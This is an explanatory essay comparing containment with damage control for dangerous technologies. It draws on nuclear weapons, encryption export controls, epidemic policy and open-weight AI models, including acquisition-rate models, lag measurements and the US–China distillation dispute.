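# Damage Control and Containment for Dangerous Technologies That Cannot Be Kept Secret

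## The argument for limiting harm instead of keeping a technology secret

Containment is any attempt to stop or slow the development or spread of a dangerous technology, by secrecy, restricted access, export control or treaty. Damage control assumes the technology will spread, and tries to reduce the resulting harm and increase the benefits. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of containment. For decades, states have used a treaty, an inspection agency and controls on enriched uranium to keep the number of countries with the bomb small. With cars, societies chose damage control. Road deaths rose as cars spread, but began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on how societies adjust to new technologies, attributes the fall to seatbelts, crumple zones, airbags, speed limits, safety campaigns and a change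 in attitudes to drink-driving.

Road safety is an easy case, though, because most drivers do not want to crash, and even drunk drivers do not look for ways to defeat safety measures. Harm is harder to limit when people would deliberately use a technology against others, because attackers can adapt to defenses.

Much of the current dispute is about artificial intelligence, particularly language models. A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and in doing so becomes able to answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, while others publish them for anyone to download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall these open weights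 once they are published.

### Five links from invention to damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route from a technology to its damage into five steps. The paper is about AI, but the scheme fits other technologies just as well. In the first step, development, someone creates a capability. In the second, diffusion, the capability becomes available to various users. The third is use, when someone employs it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or by accident. If the use goes badly enough, it leads to the fourth step, an initial harm, which is the first damaging event. The fifth is impact, the loss of life, money or security that results from that event.

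Containment acts on development (whether anyone builds the technology) and diffusion (who gets hold of it). Bernardi and colleagues call measures at these two stages "capability-modifying". The category is somewhat wider than containment because it also includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes what spreads without necessarily slowing the spread.

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for measures at the three later links, which reduce the expected harm from a given spread of a given capability. To judge an adaptation, one holds fixed which capabilities exist and who has them, and asks how much less damage they would do if society changed in some other respect. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to a technology ordinarily includes seizing its benefits, but they set the benefits aside to concentrate on harm. Damage control is a little broader because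 it covers both.

Adaptation comes in three kinds: avoidance, defence and remedy. Each is meant for cases where earlier efforts have failed. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate them with spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to particular recipients. Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose language model to write such messages to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to get into its computers. Sending the messages is the use. The initial harm occurs if an employee falls for one and the criminal gets in. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the stolen documents to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

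Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or more expensive. The manufacturer can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, so that the criminal has nobody to write to. The state can also threaten punishment. Bernardi and colleagues count the threat of prison as avoidance because it deters people before the crime, although the sentence itself comes after.

Defence lowers the chance that the messages work, on the assumption that criminals will send them anyway. The company trains its staff to recognise them and installs software that flags suspicious mail. It can also limit the most sensitive files to a handful of employees, who need a colleague's approval to open them, so that a criminal who deceives one employee does not get everything.

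Remedy assumes that the criminal has already stolen the documents. If the company has planted misleading files on its servers, the buyer cannot tell which designs to trust. Governments can also make it less attractive for engineers to work for the foreign state, since documents are often of little use without the unwritten know-how of the people who produced them. A measure counts as a remedy because of the link it acts on, regardless of when someone takes it. The decoy files, for example, have to be in place before the theft, so a society that waits for the harm before thinking about remedies will have lost some of the best ones.

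The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, uses a lower-stakes version of the example, in which the phishing is an ordinary financial scam. Avoidance means laws that the authorities visibly enforce and better ways to detect misuse. Defence means better spam filters and a public that knows to be suspicious. Remedy means insurance or a compensation scheme that returns some or all of the money. How much damage control can achieve depends greatly on the kind of harm. Remedy can undo nearly all of the loss from a scam, but it cannot do the same once a weapon design is in foreign hands.

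None of these measures changes the language model, and most of them would work equally well against a criminal who wrote every message by hand. This is an advantage when nobody knows which model an attacker will use, or whether the attacker will use one at all.

Some restrictions are damage control rather than containment. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences. Even when this screening is strict, it counts as avoidance, a form of damage control, because it denies a would-be attacker a material without limiting the spread of AI. Staged release, in which a technology is published in steps with time to observe between them, is a form of containment because it slows diffusion. Yet Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society longer to adapt. A good part of the case for containment is that it can support damage control in this way.

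A society's general ability to do all this is called resilience. Bernardi and colleagues use the word to mean the capacity to adapt. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a wider definition, which has become more useful: how well a society's systems can resist a shock or harm, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. For instance, a second login step helps an organisation resist cyberattacks. Splitting its network into sealed sections lets it absorb an intrusion while the essential parts keep running, and offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom. Adapting means changing the system so that the next attack does less damage, for example by rewarding firms that improve their security and report incidents.

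### Epidemics, climate and the word "mitigation"

Public health officials have long worked with a similar distinction. *Searching for Digital Technologies in Containment and Mitigation Strategies* reports that the World Health Organization defines containment as preventing or delaying the spread of an infection, and mitigation as reducing the impact of the pandemic. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, Singapore's government described containment as "stopping the spread of the virus" and mitigation as "caring for those who fall ill".

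Bernardi and colleagues draw directly on a similar distinction in climate policy. A country can cut its emissions to limit climate change itself, or it can reduce the damage from the change that still happens by adapting, for example by building flood defences and planting different crops. Governments do both at once. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that adaptation made up 27% of all climate finance.

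Epidemiologists use "mitigation" to mean dealing with the effects of a disease that is already spreading, but in climate policy the word has the opposite sense of dealing with the cause. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in a glossary entry reproduced in Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Climate Change) Mitigation*, defines it as human intervention to reduce emissions or enhance the sinks that absorb greenhouse gases. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) uses the word as epidemiologists do. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017), a glossary entry, defines it as lessening the adverse impacts of a hazardous event and notes that climate policy uses the term differently.

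| Field | Acting on the source or the spread | Acting on the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | Containment | Mitigation |
| Climate change | Mitigation | Adaptation |
| Dangerous technologies | Containment | Damage control |

Writers on AI use both vocabularies, so those who favour "mitigating" AI risk may mean either strategy. The argument below uses "mitigation" in the epidemiologists' sense.

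Neither comparison is exact. Unlike a virus, a technology spreads through the choices of people who publish, sell, copy or steal it, and those people respond to laws and incentives. Every tonne of greenhouse gas that a country does not emit helps a little. Partly containing a technology may help in the same proportionate way if the harm grows with the number of people who have it. It helps much less if one determined group can do the worst of the damage alone and gets the technology anyway.

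### The argument, step by step

The case for damage control over secrecy has four premises.

1. The technology will reach those who would misuse it, whatever any one holder does.
2. Holding it back costs benefits and defences.
3. Preparation can greatly reduce the harm done after it spreads.
4. Benign applications offset or reduce the harm.

So effort should go to benign applications and mitigation, not secrecy.

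Premise 1 is a prediction only about what a single holder can achieve. A company that locks up its own model does not stop its rivals from building another, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) estimates that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones. It does not follow that all the holders acting together, for example under a treaty, would also fail. The premise also gives no date. "Will reach" could mean next spring or in thirty years, and a policy that makes no sense in one case could be well worth having in the other.

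The losses in premise 2 arise because the same knowledge can be used for good and bad ends. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of virology. A developer that removes virology knowledge from a model may hinder a terrorist, but also hinders students and the scientists trying to fight disease. Premise 2 includes defences as well as benefits because some of the people shut out would have used the technology for protection.

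The conclusion depends most on premise 3, for which the evidence about AI is thin. The fall in road deaths shows that preparation can work on a large scale. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence that most resilience measures are effective. Many are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation, and most of the report's examples are precedents unrelated to AI. Preparation may also be too slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

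Premise 4 combines two claims that need separate support. A benign application is any use of the dangerous technology that does good, and a defensive application is a benign one that directly reduces the harm from hostile uses. Using a language model to draft a hospital's medical notes may bring large benefits, but it does nothing for the victim of a cyberattack. Those benefits can only offset the harm, in that society's total gains might exceed its total losses. This will not persuade people who refuse to trade one person's convenience against another's life, or who think the possible losses are catastrophic. Software that finds security holes so that engineers can close them does reduce the harm, but attackers can use it to search for holes too. The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, and it is not guaranteed to favour defenders.

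### From "cannot" to "should not"

The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. Trying to contain a technology may be worthwhile even if nobody can fully contain it, because an attempt that eventually fails may do considerable good first.

The WHO has argued both for and against shifting from containment to mitigation. In late April 2009, with swine flu outbreaks confirmed in the United States, Mexico and Canada, its Director-General, Margaret Chan, concluded that the virus was already too widespread to contain. "The current focus should be on mitigation measures", Chan said in *Statement by WHO Director-General, Dr Margaret Chan* (2009), which also advised countries against closing their borders. In March 2020, with COVID-19 spreading, Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, rejected such a shift. "It's not about either containment or mitigation, it's about both",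 Tedros told reporters, according to World Economic Forum's *Latest COVID-19 news from Monday's WHO briefing* (2020). Three days later, having just described the outbreak as a pandemic, Tedros told diplomats that the idea of shifting from containment to mitigation was "wrong and dangerous", according to The Business Standard's *WHO's Tedros urges world to 'double down' against virus pandemic*.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. According to Tedros, only a handful of countries had sustained local transmission in March 2020. Most still had scattered cases or identifiable clusters, so there was a lot left to contain. In *Containment as Signal*, the risk communication specialists Sandman and Lanard (2009) called an influenza pandemic unstoppable, but they still thought containment sensible at the outset in countries with few or no cases. It could spread the illness out, so that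 fewer people needed a hospital bed at the same time, and above all it could gain time. Once the virus was circulating widely in a country, they thought the government should give containment up. Since containment would eventually fail in either case, they based the decision on how far the disease had already spread and what delay would gain.

The four premises do not address these points. Premise 2 establishes that containment has drawbacks, but does not weigh them against the value of a delay or of keeping the technology from some of the people who would misuse it. The premises support one of three conclusions, depending on the result of that comparison.

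The weakest claim is that societies should add damage control to containment. It assumes only that containment will sometimes fail and that preparation does some good when it does. Bernardi and colleagues hold this view. They still regard restrictions as crucial, and their main fear about their paper is that readers will take it as a call to relax them. In July 2026 the Singapore Consensus moved the same way, making societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research beside risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems and control after deployment. Its contributors reasoned that growing misuse and malfunction had shown prevention alone to be insufficient.

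A stronger conclusion is that most of the effort should shift to damage control. This follows only if the next hour or dollar spent on preparation does more good than one spent on restriction. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner takes this position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She insists that opponents of restriction must do more than show that it fails, since that "doesn't help at all with the underlying problem". She still favours limited delays to lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people learn that a capability is coming and when it becomes widely available.

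The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They estimate that restricting AI can gain a few months at most. A restriction that depends on one chokepoint can also collapse all at once, for example if a technical advance makes powerful models cheap to train, and the damage will be worse in a society that has made no other preparations. They grant that restricting access may help in the short run. They also concede that their own proposal, resilience, requires legislatures, agencies and many local bodies to work together, while a government can impose restrictions on a few companies by executive action. Preparation that would work in theory may therefore not happen, which weakens the case for moving effort towards it.

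The strongest conclusion is that societies should abandon containment altogether. This holds only if restriction does more harm than good even as a temporary measure, and even when many holders cooperate, which is far more than the four premises establish. Few writers defend the conclusion without exceptions. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, came close when it called keeping the technology from bad actors "futile", but it also said in *Why Release a Large Language Model* that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because no one could know what it might be capable of.

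## Why some technologies cannot be kept secret

The first premise is that a dangerous technology will reach people who would misuse it, no matter what any one holder does. How true this is depends on whether the holder is trying to withhold the fact that the technology is possible, the knowledge of how to make it, or the scarce materials and machines needed to make it.

The fact that a technology works usually gets out first, often the moment someone uses it. That alone helps rivals, because a government that knows a bomb will work can justify spending that would otherwise look like a gamble. Even silence can alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Know-how tends to stay secret for some years, until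 others rediscover it, buy it or steal it. Materials such as plutonium can stay scarce for decades because, unlike information, they can't be copied.

### Nuclear weapons

Even before Hiroshima, scientists on the American bomb project were arguing about how long the know-how would stay secret. In June 1945 seven of them in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. They warned that Soviet physicists knew enough to retrace the American work within a few years, and they doubted that the United States could monopolize the world's uranium. They concluded that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race.

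Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The report explained the physics and outlined how the project had made its fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, but it left out the design of the bomb. Critics objected that it would save Soviet scientists from pursuing dead ends, and a Moscow publisher had published a Russian translation by early 1946.

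The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 assumed that the American monopoly on knowledge would not last. Its main drafters, who included Robert Oppenheimer, noted that every way of making a bomb required uranium. They proposed that an international body should own the mines and the plants. Any uranium plant the body did not own would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess what a country meant to do with it. The Soviet Union rejected a revised version of the plan. Congress, meanwhile, passed a law that relied on secrecy and shut out even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

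The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Only weeks earlier, the CIA had put the most probable date at mid-1953. The Soviet device closely followed an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two, so secrecy would probably not have lasted much longer without spying. Uranium was also a serious obstacle, and the first Soviet reactor, which started up in 1946, depended partly on uranium that Soviet teams had seized in Germany.

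In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested how much protection the remaining secrets gave. According to Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory hired three physicists with new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics, and asked them to design a credible weapon using only unclassified information. They worked from May 1964 to April 1967 and succeeded. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, the State Department official Fulton told colleagues that the three had worked only part-time and that the result had fairly serious implications for arms control.

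According to the National Security Archive's summary, the experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. That goes further than the test, in which three people produced a design on paper. They did not have to obtain fissile material, which is most of the difficulty. The wartime American project spent roughly $2 billion, with more than 80% going to the sites that made enriched uranium and plutonium and about 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

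Controls on fissile material have worked far better than secrecy because inspectors can weigh uranium, count it and seal it in containers, and a plant for enriching it is expensive and hard to hide. A country that learns how a bomb works still has to build such a plant or find a supplier, and either may attract attention years before the country has a weapon. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

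Material controls are only part of the reason so few countries have built nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan could have built them and chose not to, partly because they had American protection. The controls have also sometimes failed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. So the know-how for making the material leaked, much as the know-how for making the bomb had. But Khan's customers still needed years to build working plants, and Libya gave up in 2003 before it had one.

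### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It requires no scarce material like uranium, only an ordinary computer and the right instructions. Even so, the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition for much of the 1990s, and companies needed a licence to export it. In practice, they could freely sell abroad only software with weak keys, typically 40 bits long. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university workstations.

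Secrecy had already failed to protect the underlying mathematics. By 1973 mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret, but by 1977 American academics had found the same methods independently, without any leak, and published them.

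In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann used those published methods in Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program that gave anyone strong encryption. Copies soon turned up abroad, and in 1993 American customs officials began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann for exporting munitions without a licence. Prosecutors dropped it in 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

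Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption method along with its source code. Officials said this required an arms export licence, so Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the rule violated freedom of speech. A district court agreed, and an appeals panel upheld the ruling in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

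The government had been loosening its controls on encryption exports in steps since 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail encryption products of any strength after a review. It also let people publish source code if they notified the authorities. By that time foreigners could get encryption elsewhere. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in mass-market software, where most people use whatever comes with the program, but they did little to stop anyone determined to get it.

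### Several ways out at once

A holder usually has to guard against several kinds of loss at once. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for AI. A group that a company has shut out might develop its own model, steal one, benefit from a leak, copy abilities from a model it can query, buy access through a middleman, or wait for a competitor to release something comparable. Commey gives each group an acquisition rate, the chance per unit of time that it obtains the technology or an adequate substitute despite the restriction.

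Suppose that one route has a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that it has still not worked after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718, and the average wait is 1/λ years. If there are three independent routes, the group goes without the technology only as long as all three fail. Multiplying the three chances of failure gives

e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × e^(−λ₃t) = e^(−(λ₁+λ₂+λ₃)t)

so the rates simply add up. As an invented example, take yearly rates of 0.20 for theft, 0.30 for independent development and 0.45 for a comparable release by someone else.

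| Routes open | Total yearly rate | Average wait | Chance of acquisition within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft only | 0.20 | 5 years | 33% |
| Development only | 0.30 | 3.3 years | 45% |
| Release by others only | 0.45 | 2.2 years | 59% |
| All three | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 85% |
| Theft and development | 0.50 | 2 years | 63% |

None of the routes is very fast alone, but together they give the group the technology in about a year on average. Closing the largest one nearly doubles the wait, which may help a lot, but the group will still more likely than not have the technology within two years. The total of 0.95 is also the rate that Commey assumes for sophisticated adversaries, but that figure is illustrative too. Commey notes that nobody has measured how long such groups really need.

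The number of groups that would have to go without the technology also matters. If ten groups each have a rate of only 0.05 per year, a given group will take 20 years on average to get it. The first of the ten will get it after two years on average, and the last after about 59. Restriction could therefore delay most of the damage for decades, unless one group could do the worst of it alone.

Unlike encryption, a nuclear weapon requires a material that is slow to obtain as well as a design. Having several routes to the same thing shortens the wait, because a group can use whichever works first, but a group that needs two things must wait for the slower one. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a group looks for both at once, with a yearly rate of 0.95 for a design and 0.02 for fissile material. It will wait 50.02 years on average. If someone hands it the design on the first day, the average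 wait will still be 50 years. Keeping the design secret therefore adds only about a week to the average wait, and the rest of the delay comes from the material. This is why a country could lose nearly all its nuclear secrets and still see few new nuclear powers.

The adding-up rule fails when the routes are not independent. Closing one may lead a group to put more effort into another. If the group in the table responds to losing the largest route by doubling its rate of theft to 0.40, the total is 0.70 and the average wait is 1.4 years, not two. A single event can also open a route for everybody. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, people all over the world could download it on the same day. Commey's model excludes such common shocks, as Commey acknowledges.

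Uncertainty about the rates, by contrast, lowers the chance of early acquisition. If the total rate is equally likely to be 0.10 or 1.80, it still averages 0.95, but the chance of acquisition within two years is 58%, against 85% when the rate is certainly 0.95. The chance is lower because in half of the cases the secret is much safer than it would be at the average rate. Someone who is confident that a technology will leak soon should therefore be confident about the rate, and few people have good grounds for that.

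Constant rates are also a strong assumption, because they imply that a group that has tried for three years without success is no closer than when it started. That may be roughly right for burglars waiting for a guard to make a mistake, but it is wrong for engineers, whose work accumulates. A rate can also rise as a technology gets cheaper. At a constant rate of 0.20 per year, the chance of acquisition within five years is 63%, but if the rate starts at 0.20 and doubles every year, the chance is more than 99.9%.

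### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

There is good reason to expect the rates to rise in AI. Toner distinguishes between frontier targets, which are policy targets that concern the most advanced system at the time, and fixed-capability targets, which concern a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the American power grid. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so only a few companies can afford it. But once one of them reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching that level falls quickly.

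The cost of matching an existing AI model falls for several reasons. Chips do more calculations for the same money, and researchers find ways to train an equally good model with fewer calculations. Many publish their methods. Followers also know that the goal is attainable and can skip some of the failed experiments, as did the outsiders who replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 within months in 2019. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

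Most misuse requires a fixed level of capability. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs a model that is good enough for the job, not the best one in the world. Cheaper systems reach that level every year, so a restriction aimed at misuse has to cover more and more of them. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. At first a government could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually it would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear bombs have not developed this way, which is a large part of why inspectors have been able to keep up.

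Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Training a leading model can take hundreds of thousands of them, and a government can count, license and track those. Toner therefore considers chip export controls a realistic way to limit how many players can train frontier models. They cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. After training, the material bottleneck largely disappears, because the result is a file. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

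Hardware still partly limits who can run the largest models. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. A lone criminal with a laptop could not do this, but could pay someone else to run the model. A state or a large criminal organisation could obtain the hardware more easily.

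### How far behind open weights are

The time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable one that anyone can download gives a rough idea of how long a company can withhold a given capability. The most detailed measurement for computer hacking is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated attacks against computer networks, and put the lag at four to seven months. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

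On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The main simulated attack requires a model to complete 32 steps across a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse in the network attack than a model released seven months before it. However, on tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

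The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, which favoured the models and makes the results a weaker guide to how they would do against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which put them at a disadvantage. AISI warns that the lag does not predict how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

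Newer and broader measurements give a similar picture, with no clear trend.

| Source | What the researchers compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The October 2026 figure is for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested. Since Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, the figure does not show that the gap has widened again. A lag of a few months is not necessarily small. Epoch AI calculated in May that the average four-month gap in general capability was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models,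 even though it was probably the best open model when it came out.

The estimated lag also depends considerably on the choice of test. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results from 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on benchmarks with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look better than it is. If so, estimates that rely on public tests are too short.

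All these measurements depend on what companies choose to publish, which could change. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max as available only through Alibaba's servers. If the leading Chinese companies all withheld their weights, the lag would grow, perhaps by a lot. An American company cannot cause this by withholding its own model, but governments acting together might.

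### Learning from a rival's answers

Even if a company keeps its model's weights perfectly secure, others can copy some of the model's capabilities. In distillation, developers put questions to a strong "teacher" model and use the answers to train a weaker "student". A Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

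One of the papers shows how little material an experiment can require. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was economic, since a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it. The student model can learn selected skills from the teacher model, though not all of them, and this could weaken the effect of the chip controls even though the training still takes computing power.

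By April 2026, the White House had accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Moonshot had allegedly distilled 18 American models.

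The agencies also alleged that the companies got round access restrictions by spreading their requests over many accounts and platforms, going through proxies and resellers, and removing information that would identify the user. The Associated Press journalist Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that they saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Such requests are hard to block because each one may look like ordinary use by a paying customer.

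China's government rejected the accusations the next day. The Foreign Ministry attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

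This dispute is partly about what counts as theft. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, and the American agencies accept that it has legitimate uses. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. An American official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

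The first premise depends more on how much distillation contributes. The same official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *GLM-5.3*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at what it does. Even an exact count of the queries would not settle this, because it would not show how well the Chinese models would have done without them.

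If Washington is right, American companies could lengthen their lead considerably by stopping distillation, much as closing the largest route in the table doubles the wait. But they may not be able to stop it. The cybersecurity writer Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would scare Chinese laboratories. A company can close the route completely by not selling access to its best model, but then its customers can't use the model either. And if distillation is only one factor among several, the Chinese companies' own engineers would still reach the same level somewhat later.

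Distillation is less useful for taking the lead, because a student model needs a teacher that is already ahead. It mainly helps followers reach a level that someone else has attained. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily could come to depend on others' breakthroughs. This leaves the leading company with some advantage for a frontier target, but followers are the problem for a fixed-capability target, because the worry there is that many people will eventually have a model good enough to do harm.

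## Whether imperfect containment is worth its cost

Whether imperfect containment is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents before it fails and on its drawbacks. Withholding a language model may be worthwhile even if competitors can match it within months. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people are too quick to conclude that such a delay is pointless. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) described a habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all, and a rule that won't stop every dangerous project as worthless.

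### What a leaky barrier can do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would misuse a new technology if they could get it freely, and that each would do $1 million of damage a year. Over five years, they would do $5 billion of damage.

Now suppose the government restricts the technology. Of the 1,000 people, 900 are opportunists who lose interest once it takes real effort to get. The other 100 are determined, and each has an acquisition rate of 0.5 per year, which means an average wait of two years. After five years, 92% of them will have the technology. A critic could fairly say the restriction has failed against nearly everyone who tried to get round it.

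Yet it has prevented about 94% of the damage. The average time for which a determined user has the technology during the five years is

5 − (1 − e^(−0.5 × 5)) / 0.5 = 3.16 years

so the 100 of them do $316 million of damage. Of the $4.68 billion saved, $4.5 billion comes from the opportunists who gave up, and only $184 million from delaying the others.

The restriction is worth having only if it costs less than the roughly $940 million a year it saves. The cost includes enforcement and whatever honest users lose by going without the technology.

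The result also depends on who does the damage. If the opportunists are harmless and the 100 determined users each do $10 million of damage per year, the total without a restriction is again $5 billion, but the restriction now prevents only 37% of it. If the whole $5 billion comes from one attack, by whichever of the 100 gets the technology first, the restriction postpones that attack by about a week on average. Postponing a single attack, even for a long time, saves little unless people use the time to prepare.

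Deterring casual users can even be harmful. The American controls on encryption mostly left ordinary customers, not criminals or spies, with weaker protection.

### When everyone expects the others to go ahead

Whether a technology spreads depends partly on what people decide, so a prediction that it will spread can be self-fulfilling. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, gives the example of a business owner who believes that AI will replace 80% of the workforce and may therefore dismiss most of the staff. Tang (2026) points out that this doesn't show the prediction was accurate, because the owner brought it about. Similarly, if each developer reasons that the others will build a dangerous technology anyway, all of them will build it, including those who would have preferred that nobody did.

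Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later decided that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed, and left the American project.

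How far beliefs about rivals are to blame depends on what developers would do if they trusted one another. Some would go ahead even if they were certain that every rival would stop, because they would then have the market to themselves. Only a penalty would change their minds. Others would hold back if their rivals did, so a small loss of trust can change their decision. Suppose there are five developers, each willing to hold back if there is at least an even chance that the other four all will. If each is 90% sure of each rival, the chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and nobody builds. At 80%, the chance falls to 41%, and everybody builds.

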